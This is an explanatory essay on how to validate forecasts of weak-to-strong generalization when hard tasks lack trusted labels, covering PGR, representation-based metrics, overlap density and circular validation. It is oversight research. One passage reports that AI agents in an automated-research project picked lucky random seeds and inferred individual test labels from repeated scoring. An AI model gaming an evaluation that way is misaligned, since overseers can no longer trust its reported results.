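# Validating weak-to-strong forecasts when hard tasks have no trusted labels

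## What is a weak-to-strong forecast, and what would validating one involve?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model to become more accurate than the less capable model whose imperfect answers it was trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in an OpenAI experiment about oversight. Developers steer today's chatbots largely by having people rate the chatbots' answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a program too long and intricate for anyone to check, many of the ratings will be wrong. The experiment uses a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of the future one, so that researchers can study now how well a strong model learns from a weak one.

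A weak-to-strong forecast is a prediction of how weak-to-strong training will turn out, made before anyone trains the strong model. An overseer would most want one for the target task, a hard task where nobody has correct answers to check the trained model against. Burns and colleagues listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably estimate a model's error without labels. Researchers have since proposed forecasts that aim to do this. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) is one of several papers that compute them from the two models' internal representations. Researchers tested these forecasts on tasks where they had the correct answers, and it is unclear how far such tests support using a forecast where the answers are missing.

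### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues studied language models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task: 22 standard language datasets recast as yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater would prefer. The procedure for a language dataset is as follows.

1. Split the dataset in half and fine-tune a small model on the correct answers to one half. This model is the weak supervisor.
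2. Have the weak supervisor answer the other half. Its answers, right and wrong alike, are the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. The result is the student.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on correct answers instead. This is the ceiling model, an estimate of what the large model can do with good supervision.
5. Score all three models on separate test questions, using the correct answers.

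Two numbers summarise the outcome. The gain is the weak supervisor's error minus the student's error on the same task, so it is positive when the student is better. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between weak supervisor and ceiling model that the student covers:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student's gain is 10 percentage points out of the 20 between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would have a gain and a PGR of zero.

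All three accuracies depend on trusted labels, meaning answers known to be correct or reliable enough to measure error against. The ceiling model needs them for both training and scoring. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with openly available models. In its setup, correct answers train the supervisor and score every model, while the supervisor's predictions train the student and determine when its training stops. An overseer without trusted labels can therefore still produce a student, since a person can take the supervisor's place, but cannot compute the student's gain or PGR. Burns and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that nobody will have correct labels for tasks that only superhuman models can solve, but they allowed themselves such labels for scientific and evaluation purposes.

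Gain and PGR can also rank students differently. In a side experiment on image classification, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old model, to supervise two newer ones.

| Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

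ViT-B/8 is the more accurate student and has the larger gain, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. It is the better choice for someone who wants a good classifier, though PGR might matter more when studying how much ability weak supervision leaves unused. PGR also becomes uninformative when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor's performance. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its comparisons because all the models were close to perfect on them.

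The ceiling is not a strict upper limit either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked at test questions that the weak supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The student models answered 42.2% of these correctly on average, so a student can pick up knowledge from its supervisor that training on correct answers did not bring out.

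Forecasts are useful because weak-to-strong results vary so much between tasks. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues' largest students often had a PGR above 50%. In reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10%. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess, so applying a rule of thumb from one to the other would have been misleading.

### What a forecast is for

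An overseer might use a forecast to choose among several weak supervisors, to decide whether to train a student, or to decide whether to rely on the student's answers. Each decision requires a different prediction.

Choosing a supervisor takes only a ranking. If the forecast puts the possible supervisors in the right order by the error of the student each would produce, the overseer can pick the best one without knowing any of the errors. Deciding whether to train takes the sign of the gain, because the obvious alternative is to use the weak supervisor directly. (There is another alternative, which is to use the strong model without any fine-tuning. Some of Burns and colleagues' chess students, taught by much weaker supervisors, did worse than the same model did untrained. A positive gain would not have revealed that.)

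A forecast can rank supervisors correctly even when every gain is negative. If three weak supervisors have accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%, and their students would reach 84%, 81% and 77%, a forecast that ranks the supervisors in that order is correct. But the gains are −6, −4 and −3 points, so an overseer who took the forecast as a reason to train would replace a better labeller with a worse one, whichever supervisor they chose.

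Negative gains seem to be uncommon in the published language-model experiments, though they are easy to construct. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) includes simulations that swap the two roles, so the model with better representations teaches the one with worse representations, and the student ends up less accurate than its supervisor. A similar pattern appeared without a deliberate swap when the models had few samples for learning their representations, because the nominally stronger model behaved like the weaker one. An overseer who judges strength by model size alone could therefore assign the roles the wrong way round.

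Ranking supervisors by gain can select the wrong one. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that learn linearly and whose error is the average squared difference from the truth. One of their small examples has two supervisors with gains of −1 and 3. The functions they give imply that the supervisor with a gain of −1 has an error of 3.25 and its student 4.25, while the supervisor with a gain of 3 has an error of 11.25 and its student 8.25. The second student is worse, and its gain is larger only because its supervisor was so poor. If the overseer must train a student on one of the two, the supervisor with the negative gain is the right choice, but the best option is to use that supervisor directly without training a student.

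Li and Cai also separate three standards of success that are easy to confuse: beating one's own supervisor, beating the best available supervisor, and matching a student trained on correct labels. Meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, a student that scores 70% beats its own supervisor at 60% but loses to another at 75%.

Relying on the student is the most demanding use of a forecast, because the overseer needs to know how large the student's error is. Even an exact forecast of the student's gain over its supervisor is not enough. A 10-point gain could mean that a supervisor with 60% accuracy taught a student that reaches 70%, or that a supervisor with 85% accuracy taught one that reaches 95%. To calculate the student's error from the gain, the overseer has to know the supervisor's error on the target task, and measuring that requires trusted labels. A forecast could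 predict the student's error directly, but someone would still have to check that the prediction is right.

### Validating a student and validating a forecast

Validating a student means finding out whether one trained model is good enough. The overseer trains the student and measures its error on test questions with trusted labels. One measurement answers the question for that model and that task. It also makes the forecast redundant, because a student that passes is usable regardless of what anyone predicted.

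Validating a forecast means finding out whether the prediction method works, and a single success is very weak evidence that it does. Burns and colleagues found a positive PGR in nearly all the settings they tried, and EleutherAI found one on all 21 of the datasets it kept. A forecast that always predicted "positive gain" would have been right almost every time in both studies without containing any information about the models. A fair test of whether a forecast can predict the sign of the gain needs many runs in which the gain was negative, so that researchers can see whether the forecast identifies them.

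The evidence therefore has to consist of many predictions, each paired with the outcome that researchers then measured against trusted labels. The claims these pairs can support depend on how researchers compare them. Xue and colleagues held the strong model fixed and varied the weak one, using 150 small transformers on molecular tasks, 22 text-embedding models on two ethics datasets, and 28 language models on three further language datasets. They trained a student for each weak model, measured the student's error, and reported the Spearman correlation between that error and their metric. Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists, so the coefficient would have been the same if every student had been 20 points less accurate. The high correlations they found are good evidence that the metric can rank supervisors, but they don't show whether any student beat its own supervisor.

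Goel and colleagues tested a different forecast, based on how similar the supervisor's answers and mistakes are to those of the untrained student. Across 180 training runs, covering 12 model pairs on 15 tasks, greater similarity went with smaller improvement, at a correlation of −0.85. After they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35. Squaring −0.35 gives about 0.12, so similarity accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation that the accuracy difference leaves unexplained. The 180 runs are also not fully independent, since they reuse the same seven models and 15 tasks. For judging whether the forecast would work on a new task, the sample size is closer to 15.

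Gain here means the trained student's improvement over its weak supervisor, not over its own starting accuracy. Goel and colleagues report average accuracies relative to the student's starting accuracy of 75.1%. The weak supervisor was 4.1 points above that and the trained student was 7.4 points above it, so the gain was 3.3 points.

Recent work at Anthropic shows that a good result with one student model can be a poor guide to the next. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents search for better training methods on a pair of small models. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. The researchers then tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, on a production-scale model. It improved accuracy by half a point, which is within the noise.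 They suspect the problem was how they elicited preferences from the larger model, and they may well be right, but the small-model result would still have been a very inaccurate forecast for the large one.

The same project shows why a prediction has to be final before anyone looks at the outcome. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used the scores to pick lucky random seeds or work out individual test labels. A researcher who adjusts a forecasting method until it matches the measured outcomes runs a milder version of this risk. Burns and colleagues guarded against it by setting aside their largest model and about half of the language datasets while they developed their methods.

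### The four parts of an assurance

An assurance is what an overseer may claim based on the evidence. It has four parts: the claim, the tasks it covers, how much confidence it warrants, and the unchecked assumptions. The table lists these parts for one validated student, the ViT-B/8 image classifier, and for one tested forecast.

| | The ViT-B/8 student of Burns and colleagues | The forecast of Xue and colleagues |
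|---|---|---|
| Claim | The student labels about 64% of images correctly, against 57% for its supervisor | The metric puts weak supervisors in roughly the right order for a given strong model |
| Tasks covered | Images like those in the ImageNet test sample | Eight molecular and language datasets, with one strong model in each of three set-ups |
| Confidence | High: with 10,000 test images, chance error in the student's score is about one point either way | Strong rank correlations in all three set-ups, but no error rate for a single choice of supervisor |
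| Unchecked assumptions | The dataset's labels are correct, and future images will resemble the tested ones | The ordering also holds for other strong models and on tasks without trusted labels |

An overseer can often raise the confidence of a forecast by claiming less, such as a ranking instead of an error rate, or by covering fewer tasks. The overseer can also extend the same claim to the target task, but if no one has tested the forecast there, this adds an unchecked assumption, and the measured confidence still applies only to the tasks that supplied the evidence. EleutherAI drew a similar conclusion from how its results varied between datasets. Even if a model generalizes as its overseers hoped, someone has to verify that it did, using a signal more reliable than the human supervision that trained it.

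## How do forecasts from representations work, and where do labels enter?

Before a language model produces an answer, it turns the input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Xue and colleagues make their forecast by comparing the representations that the weak supervisor and the strong model compute for the same inputs. They reason that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to compute answers from representations it already has, so an overseer can work out before training which patterns of answers each model could learn. Patterns that the weak supervisor can't learn cause errors in its labels, and the strong model learns those errors only to the extent that its own representations can express them.

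Xue and colleagues describe the resulting metric as predicting performance trends without labels. The final formula requires no labels, but several of the steps around it use them.

### From representations to a predicted gap

The theory treats the representations as fixed and fine-tuning as fitting a weighted sum of the numbers in them, with a penalty on large weights. This description is exact when developers freeze a model and train only a small output layer on top of it, and approximate when they fine-tune the whole model. Error here means the average squared difference from the correct answer.

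Only part of a representation matters for new inputs. Some directions vary strongly across inputs, and a reasonable sample captures them well. Xue and colleagues call these the principal representations. They assume that the remaining directions behave roughly like noise, so a model can use them to memorise training examples with almost no effect on its predictions for other inputs.

For the n inputs on which the student will train, the calculation runs as follows.

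1. Run both pretrained models on the n inputs and keep the principal part of each representation.
2. For each model, fill an n-by-n table K with the inner product of every pair of representations, which measures how similar the two inputs are in that model.
3. Convert each table into a matrix P = (K/n)(K/n + cI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and c is a positive number that grows with the penalty on large weights. The result is P_w for the weak supervisor and P_s for the strong model.

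P determines how much of a list of n answers the model can reproduce. If a pattern of answers has strength λ in K/n, the model reproduces the fraction λ/(λ + c) of it. With c = 0.1, it reproduces about 91% of a pattern of strength 1 and about 9% of a pattern of strength 0.01.

Now let y be the list of n correct answers. The weak supervisor learns P_w y, so its error is what remains, (I − P_w)y. The student picks up the part of that error which the strong model can express. Xue and colleagues prove that, with enough data,

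prediction gap ≈ ||P_s(I − P_w) y/√n||²

The prediction gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's. The double bars stand for length, and dividing by √n turns a total over the n examples into an average.

If the ceiling model is nearly perfect, the student's error is about equal to the gap. If the ceiling model makes errors, the student's error is roughly the gap plus the ceiling model's error, provided that the penalty is small and the representations are well behaved. Without those conditions, the theory gives only an upper limit, in which the square root of the student's error is at most the square root of the gap plus the square root of the ceiling model's error. For a gap of 0.16 and a ceiling error of 0.09, the student's error would be about 0.25 if the conditions hold and could be as high as 0.49 otherwise.

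### An example with a noisy supervisor

Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a task where the correct answer y has mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model's representation contains y. The weak supervisor's representation contains only a noisy version, √η·y + √(1−η)·ζ, where ζ is independent noise with variance 1 and η is the share of variance that comes from y. Both representations also include many coordinates of pure noise.

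When η = 0.6, the weak supervisor's best prediction is its blurred signal multiplied by √0.6, which gives 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error is 0.4y − 0.49ζ, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The student then learns to predict the supervisor's labels from y. Since ζ is unrelated to y, the student's best prediction is 0.6y. This leaves an error of 0.4y, with a mean square of 0.16.

So the student's error is 0.16 against the supervisor's 0.4, a gain of 0.24. It has removed the random part of the supervisor's mistakes and inherited the systematic part, which is that the supervisor's answers are too close to zero. This happens even though the student reproduces its weak labels almost perfectly on the training inputs. It memorises the noise in them through its own noise coordinates, and those hardly matter for new inputs. (On new inputs, the average squared difference between student and supervisor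 is also 0.24, which fits the result in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that misfit predicts the gain. But nobody can measure misfit until the student exists.)

The student's error does not determine its gain. Suppose another supervisor has access to y itself, but a heavy penalty on large weights shrinks its predictions to 0.6y, giving it an error of 0.16. The student again learns 0.6y and has an error of 0.16, as before, but now its gain is zero. The theorem correctly gives the same prediction gap for both supervisors.

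### What the forecast loses without the answers

The theorem contains y, which is exactly what an overseer lacks on the target task. Xue and colleagues get rid of it by using an upper limit:

prediction gap ≤ C × ||P_s(I − P_w)||²

C is the average of the squared correct answers. An overseer can compute the norm ||P_s(I − P_w)|| from unlabelled inputs. This norm is the largest factor by which the matrix P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any list of answers, so it is a worst case over every task someone could define on those inputs.

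The simplest case where this matters has two directions. Suppose the strong model can express both, so P_s is the identity. The weak supervisor can express only the first, so P_w keeps the first direction and deletes the second. Then P_s(I − P_w) keeps only the second direction and has norm 1. If the correct answers lie along the first direction, the supervisor learns them perfectly and the prediction gap is 0. If they lie along the second, the supervisor learns nothing, the student reproduces the whole error, and the gap is at its maximum. If they lie halfway between the two, the gap is half the maximum. The inputs, models and forecast are the same in all three cases.

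A small norm is therefore more informative than a large one. When the norm is near zero, the gap is small for every possible set of answers of a given size. A large norm means only that some set of answers would produce a large gap, and the overseer's task may have different answers.

Dropping y can also put supervisors in the wrong order. Keep the same strong model and compare two supervisors:

| | Keeps of direction 1 | Keeps of direction 2 | Norm | Gap if answers lie along direction 1 | Gap if answers lie along direction 2 |
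|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 30% | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Generalist | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecast ranks the generalist higher for every task. This is right if the answers lie along direction 2 but badly wrong if they lie along direction 1. The problem disappears when one supervisor keeps more of both directions than the other, because it is then the better choice for any task. So the label-free norm should work well for supervisors that differ mainly in overall quality, and less well for those with different specialities.

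Xue and colleagues derive a second version, ||P_s(I − P_w)P_s||, which gives a tighter limit when the ceiling model is accurate. In the example with η = 0.6, the first version limits the gap to 0.4, which equals the supervisor's error and so can't show that the student improves on it. The second version gives 0.16, the exact gap. It is exact here because y is the only thing the strong model's principal representation can express. Both versions equal 1 in the two-direction case, and they performed about equally well in the experiments.

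Related work on image models suggests that how much a forecast loses by not using labels varies a lot between tasks. One measure in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) had a rank correlation with accuracy of between −0.60 and −0.63 on general object recognition, but only −0.18 on scene recognition and −0.21 on remote-sensing images. The correlations are negative because lower values of the measure went with higher accuracy. The study concerns the accuracy of single models, not weak-to-strong training, but an overseer would likewise need labels to find out how well such a measure works on their dataset.

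### The experiments

Whether the norm works for real models and real tasks is an empirical question, and Xue and colleagues tested it in three set-ups.

| | Molecular | Embedding | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | MolBERT | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen-7B |
| Weak supervisors | 150 two-layer transformers | 22 text-embedding models | 28 models with under a billion parameters |
| Tasks | Three datasets on physical properties of molecules | Two datasets of moral judgements | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension |
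| Part of the model trained | Output layer only | Output layer only | Whole model |
| Student error | Average squared error | Share of wrong answers | Share of wrong answers |
| Representation used | Last layer | Last layer | Activations from all layers |

The molecular set-up follows the theory closely. The other two depart from it because they involve classification instead of predicting a number, and the language-model set-up also changes the representations during training. Even so, Xue and colleagues found that supervisors with a larger norm tended to produce students with higher error, and the rank correlation was strong on all eight datasets.

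The norm also predicted student error better than model size did, which is decent evidence that it measures more than how big the supervisor is. Some of the narrowest molecular supervisors produced better students than wider ones, probably because they had trained for longer, and the norm reflected this. Among the smaller supervisors in the language-model set-up, the norm still correlated strongly with the student's error, while representation size and the number of principal dimensions predicted it poorly.

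Each set-up compares supervisors while keeping the strong model fixed. On any one dataset, the ceiling model's error and the constant C are therefore fixed too, so ranking supervisors by prediction gap should be almost the same as ranking them by student error. This is an easier test than comparing strong models, where the ceiling would also change. The 150 molecular supervisors also share a basic architecture and a pretraining dataset, and differ only in width and length of training. They probably differ mainly in overall quality, which is a favourable case for a forecast that ignores y. The embedding and language-model supervisors vary more, so they provide a harder test, but there are far fewer of them.

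All of these correlations concern the student's error, not its gain.

### Where labels enter

An overseer can compute the norm without labels once someone has specified it exactly. But the forecast still depends on labels in several ways, some more serious than others.

The weak supervisor learns from correct answers. These don't appear in the norm, since P_w comes from the pretrained model, but the theorem depends on them. The supervisor's error equals (I − P_w)y only because the supervisor was trained to fit y and did so imperfectly. If it had learned from biased answers, its errors would have a different form, which P_w would not describe. If the supervisor is a person, P_w can't be computed at all, because nobody can extract a human rater's representations as a matrix.

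The constant C is the average squared correct answer. For yes-or-no questions with answers coded as +1 and −1, C is always 1, so computing it requires no labels. For numerical predictions, it depends on the answers. Neither C nor the ceiling model's error affects the ranking of supervisors on a single dataset. Estimating the student's error itself requires both, and measuring the ceiling model's error requires trusted labels.

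The theory also assumes that the relationship between principal representations and correct answers is nearly the same in the sample as in the whole population. This is a mild assumption for a large random sample, but unlabelled inputs can't confirm it because it involves the correct answers.

Labels can also enter through the choice of representation. Xue and colleagues used the last layer's activations in their other two set-ups, but this gave worse results in the language-model set-up, so there they used activations from all layers. They reasonably explain that fine-tuning a whole model changes its layers in complicated ways, and they present the choice as a simple heuristic and a proof of concept. However, they could only tell that the last layer was worse by comparing forecasts with student errors, and they needed correct answers to measure those errors. An overseer without labels would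 have had only the theoretical reason to switch.

The settings raise the same issue. Each P has two, a cut-off α that determines how much of the representation counts as principal and a number β that plays the role of c. In each set-up, all the weak supervisors share one pair and the strong model has its own, for a total of four settings. Xue and colleagues used one combination for all the molecular datasets and another for both embedding datasets. In the language-model set-up, they tuned the settings separately for each dataset and reported the best result. They tried two values of α, using the same value for the weak and strong models, and seven values of β for each kind of model, giving up to 2 × 7 × 7 = 98 combinations per dataset.

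### How much the tuning matters

Picking the best of 98 results can make a forecast look better than it is. With 28 supervisors, the rank correlation of a worthless metric would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the best of 98 unrelated worthless metrics would typically reach nearly 0.5. The 98 combinations here are close variants of one metric, so the actual inflation should be much smaller, but the best correlations in the language-model set-up are still not a fair estimate of what an overseer could expect.

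Xue and colleagues answer this objection well by also reporting results across the whole range of settings. Even the worst combination had a correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets, which can't be explained by selecting the best result. An overseer who had picked any combination from the same list, without looking at any labels, would have obtained a useful ranking.

A correlation of 0.6 from 28 models is fairly uncertain. Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation, turns 0.6 into 0.69 with a standard error of 1/√(28 − 3) = 0.2. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a rough 95% interval from 0.3 to 0.8. The true interval is probably wider because the 28 supervisors aren't independent. Seven belong to the LaMini family, and several others are close relatives.

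An overseer choosing between two supervisors may find it more useful to know how often the forecast would pick the better one. If the norm and the student's error have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a rank correlation of 0.6 corresponds to ordering about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The ends of the interval correspond to about 60% and 80%. A forecast this accurate would be worth having if it is easy to compute and there is nothing better, but it would be a weak basis for a high-stakes decision.

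The reply also covers only the settings that Xue and colleagues tried and the representation they had already chosen. In the embedding set-up, where they also varied the settings, they found a clearly positive correlation in most cases but not all. Suitable values also differ greatly between set-ups. For the weak supervisors, β was 0.1 in the molecular set-up and 0.0001 in the embedding set-up, and the values they tried in the language-model set-up ran from 0.2 to 8. Some of this may only reflect the numerical scale of each kind of representation, but someone applying the metric to a new kind of model would have to guess the right order of magnitude or use labels to find it. A cleaner test would choose the settings on two of the language datasets and report the correlation on the third.

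### Overlap density

An earlier proposal needs less tuning but makes a stronger assumption about the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) forecast which datasets are good for weak-to-strong training, whereas Xue and colleagues forecast which supervisors are. In Shin and colleagues' account, an input can contain an easy pattern that both models can use, a hard pattern that only the strong model can use, or both. The overlap density is the share of inputs that contain both patterns.

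Suppose a weak supervisor labels reviews as positive or negative by relying on obvious words such as "awful", and it misses sarcasm. Some sarcastic reviews also contain "awful", so the supervisor labels them correctly. From these overlapping examples, the student can learn that sarcasm goes with negative reviews, and it can then classify sarcastic reviews that contain no obvious words. In a simulation by Shin and colleagues, a student with very few overlapping examples struggled to learn the hard pattern and sometimes did worse even on easy inputs. As the share of overlapping examples grew, the student improved quickly and eventually came close to the ceiling model.

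Nobody labels real data with "easy" and "hard" patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimate the overlap in two steps. First, they treat inputs on which the weak supervisor has low confidence as containing only the hard pattern. Then, among the remaining inputs, they count as overlapping those whose representations have a large inner product with that of some low-confidence input. They set both thresholds automatically, using a method that detects sudden changes in a series. They use the estimate to decide which of several sources to collect more unlabelled data from.

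This procedure uses no correct answers after the weak supervisor has been trained, but it requires the supervisor to be less confident where it lacks the relevant knowledge. If the supervisor is confidently wrong about a group of hard inputs, the first step classifies those inputs as easy, and the estimated overlap could be high on a dataset whose labels are misleading. Checking whether the supervisor's confidence drops on the inputs it lacks the knowledge to label requires trusted labels on the same kind of input. Still, Shin and colleagues found that weak-to-strong generalization correlated with overlap density in their experiments, both with fine-tuned models and with labels combined from several weak sources.

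### Gains are harder to predict than accuracy

A forecast that predicts a student's error may not predict its gain. Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data do not determine the gain in general, but a forecast might still predict gains reasonably well in practice. Xue and colleagues did not test whether the norm predicts gains, and the closest evidence comes from a different kind of training.

In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which problems a model would improve on after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, where a program checks each final answer and there is no weak supervisor. Duan evaluated eighteen trained versions of two base models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and concentrated on problems that the base model solved in at most about a tenth of its attempts.

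A weak correlation could mean that the signal is poor or that the outcome is mostly chance. To tell which, Duan used the agreement between training runs to estimate the highest correlation that any signal could be expected to reach. This was 0.95 for one base model and 0.91 for the other, so the gains were far from random. The best signal available before training correlated at 0.52 with the first model's gains, which means it captured about 30% of the explainable variance (0.52²/0.95²).

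| Share of explainable variance captured (95% interval) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.30 (0.19 to 0.48) | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.38) |
| Final accuracy | 0.54 (0.41 to 0.68) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.69) |

Advance signals explained about twice as much of the variance in final accuracy as in gains, because final accuracy includes the model's starting ability. The effect is clearest on problems that the DeepSeek model already solved more than half the time. On these problems, its starting success rate had a correlation of 0.90 with final accuracy. Its correlation with the gain was −0.79, because the problems it solved most often had the least room for improvement.

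These signals also depended on labels. Success rates count correct answers, and some of the other signals measure how likely the base model is to produce a known correct solution, so an overseer without trusted labels would have fewer signals to use. The best predictor of a new run's gains was the outcome of another training run on the same base model. Its correlation with those gains was 0.52 for the DeepSeek model and 0.34 for the Qwen model, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the advance signals combined. But gains on the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25, so results from one model were a poor guide to the other.

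Weak-to-strong training may well behave differently, but the same concern applies to the norm. A supervisor with better labels will usually produce a better student, so a metric could predict the student's error just by tracking the supervisor's quality, without containing information about what the student adds. Xue and colleagues compared the norm with model size and representation dimension. The supervisor's own test error would be a tougher comparison, and correlating the norm with the student's gain over the supervisor would test the concern directly. Both would require only the supervisors' errors on the test sets Xue and colleagues already used to score the students.

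## Is the validation really circular?

The case against relying on these forecasts beyond the tasks where researchers tested them runs as follows.

1. A forecast deserves trust on a task only if someone has checked it against measured error on that task, or if it follows from assumptions that someone has checked.
2. Measuring error on a task requires trusted labels for that task.
3. On target tasks, overseers have no trusted labels.

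Without trusted labels, nobody can check the forecast on the hard tasks where overseers need it. They can trust it there only if its assumptions hold, but at least one assumption behind Xue and colleagues' forecast can't be tested without labels either.

Jan Leike, who worked on the original weak-to-strong experiment, described the same problem in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). He wanted to supervise models on hard yes-or-no judgements without having the answers, and asked how anyone would know they were making progress. He answered that the puzzle omits resources overseers have, such as other tasks that people can supervise and AI systems that can help them judge.

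The argument is valid, but each premise is too strong. Weaker versions are defensible, and under them the problem remains for a smaller set of tasks that have no mechanical checker and no outcome that overseers can wait for.

### Would trusted labels make the forecast pointless?

A related objection is that the forecast seems to add nothing, with or without trusted labels. An overseer who has none can't check the forecast, and one who has enough can train the student and measure its gain directly.

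A forecast can save training runs even if checking it requires trusted labels, which the circularity objection overlooks. Suppose an overseer has 28 possible supervisors and one test set with trusted labels. The same test set can score one student or 28, but each extra student requires another training run. The overseer could train five students, check whether the forecast ranks them correctly, and then use it to decide which of the other 23 are worth training. A forecast no better than chance would put all five in the right order only once in 120 times.

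That saving matters most when training is expensive and labels are cheap. On hard tasks the labels may well be the scarcer resource, so a method that needs fewer of them could be worth more. Li and Cai prove that such savings are possible for students that learn linearly. Unlabelled data already settle much of the comparison between candidate students, and trusted labels only have to supply the rest. The number of labels needed to choose among m supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unresolved directions. For three supervisors that is at most two, even if the student's representation contains thousands of numbers. (This saves labels but not training, because the method compares students that the overseer has already trained.)

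Researchers who use AI models to grade other models' answers reduce their need for expert ratings in a similar way. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) combines cheap model ratings of every item with expert ratings of a subset, and shows how to calculate how many of each a study needs. The better the model's ratings predict the experts', the fewer expert ratings are needed. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a model judge calibrated on some human labels can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, but only under certain conditions. The advantage is greatest when the judge is accurate and the rate being estimated is close to 50%.

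Both methods need some expert labels, so they resolve the dilemma only for an overseer who has a few trusted labels for the target task.

### What "circular" could mean

People might call the validation circular because of any of three faults, and each has a different remedy.

Validation is circular when an overseer fills in the missing answers with the student's own and then scores the forecast against them. Suppose a supervisor answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly, its student answers 70% correctly, and the two disagree on 20% of the questions. The real gain is −5 points. With the student's answers as the answer key, the student scores 100% and the supervisor 80%, so the gain appears to be 20 points. No student could show a negative gain on this test, so a forecast that always predicted a gain of zero or more would always be scored as correct.

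An answer key from a similar model causes a milder version of the same distortion, because any mistake the two models share counts as correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns of this problem in ordinary training, where one bias can raise both a model's reward and its reported score if developers use related judges for training and evaluation. It recommends an outside reference that developers freeze in advance and keep independent of training.

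Validation can easily become partly circular when expert time is short. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in one test suite, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper's agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. Every agent and judge also belonged to a single model family. The paper acknowledges both limitations.

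The usual defence is to use different models to write, answer and grade the questions. For the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 Mini generated the questions and reference answers, and a panel of three models from three providers graded seven others. The stated reason is that these groups share no training pipeline. However, one of the models tested was GPT-5, which is presumably closely related to GPT-5 Mini. The researchers also looked for questions on which small models outscored frontier models, which could mean that the reference answer was wrong and the small models had repeated the error. They found this on fewer than 0.1% of items. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check can't detect errors that the frontier models also make.

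The published tests of weak-to-strong forecasts aren't circular, since Xue and colleagues scored students against the datasets' own answers. Validation would become circular if an overseer extended those tests to the target task by having a strong model write the answer key.

Another possible complaint is that every check relies on a further check, a version of which philosophers of science have debated for decades. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes Harry Collins's claim that scientists judge an instrument to be good because its results are good, and judge the results to be good because the instrument is. Collins concluded that only an agreement from outside the experiment can end the argument. Allan Franklin replied that physicists can reasonably end it themselves by calibrating the instrument. The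 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* also covers Ian Hacking's argument that if two instruments that work on different physical principles show the same pattern, it would be a preposterous coincidence for both to be wrong.

Leike raised the regress in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He considered paying alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, to label examples of alignment research. He worried that their labels could be wrong because the researchers disagree so much, and later remarked that nothing is truly ground truth.

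This is correct, but it applies to every measurement, and it usually stops mattering once the remaining doubt is small compared with the effect. If 2% of a test set's labels are wrong, they can shift each student's score by at most 2 points. If the measured difference between two students is 10 points, the true difference is still at least 6.

Validation on the target task lacks information. Unlabelled data can fit several answers, as Li and Cai proved for the gain. A more independent judge of the same data would not help, because the data would look identical whichever answer was correct. The overseer needs either some trusted labels or a well-supported assumption that rules out all but one answer. Calling this problem "circular" is misleading, since nobody has assumed the conclusion. The published tests are sound measurements of other tasks, but how much we can infer from them about the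 target task is an open question.

### Evidence from other tasks

It is reasonable to trust a forecast on a new task to the extent that the task resembles those where the forecast has already worked, in the respects that affect its accuracy. Engineers trust a formula for the load on a bridge they have not built yet because it worked for other bridges and they understand why. Requiring a check on the target task itself would rule out most predictions that people sensibly rely on.

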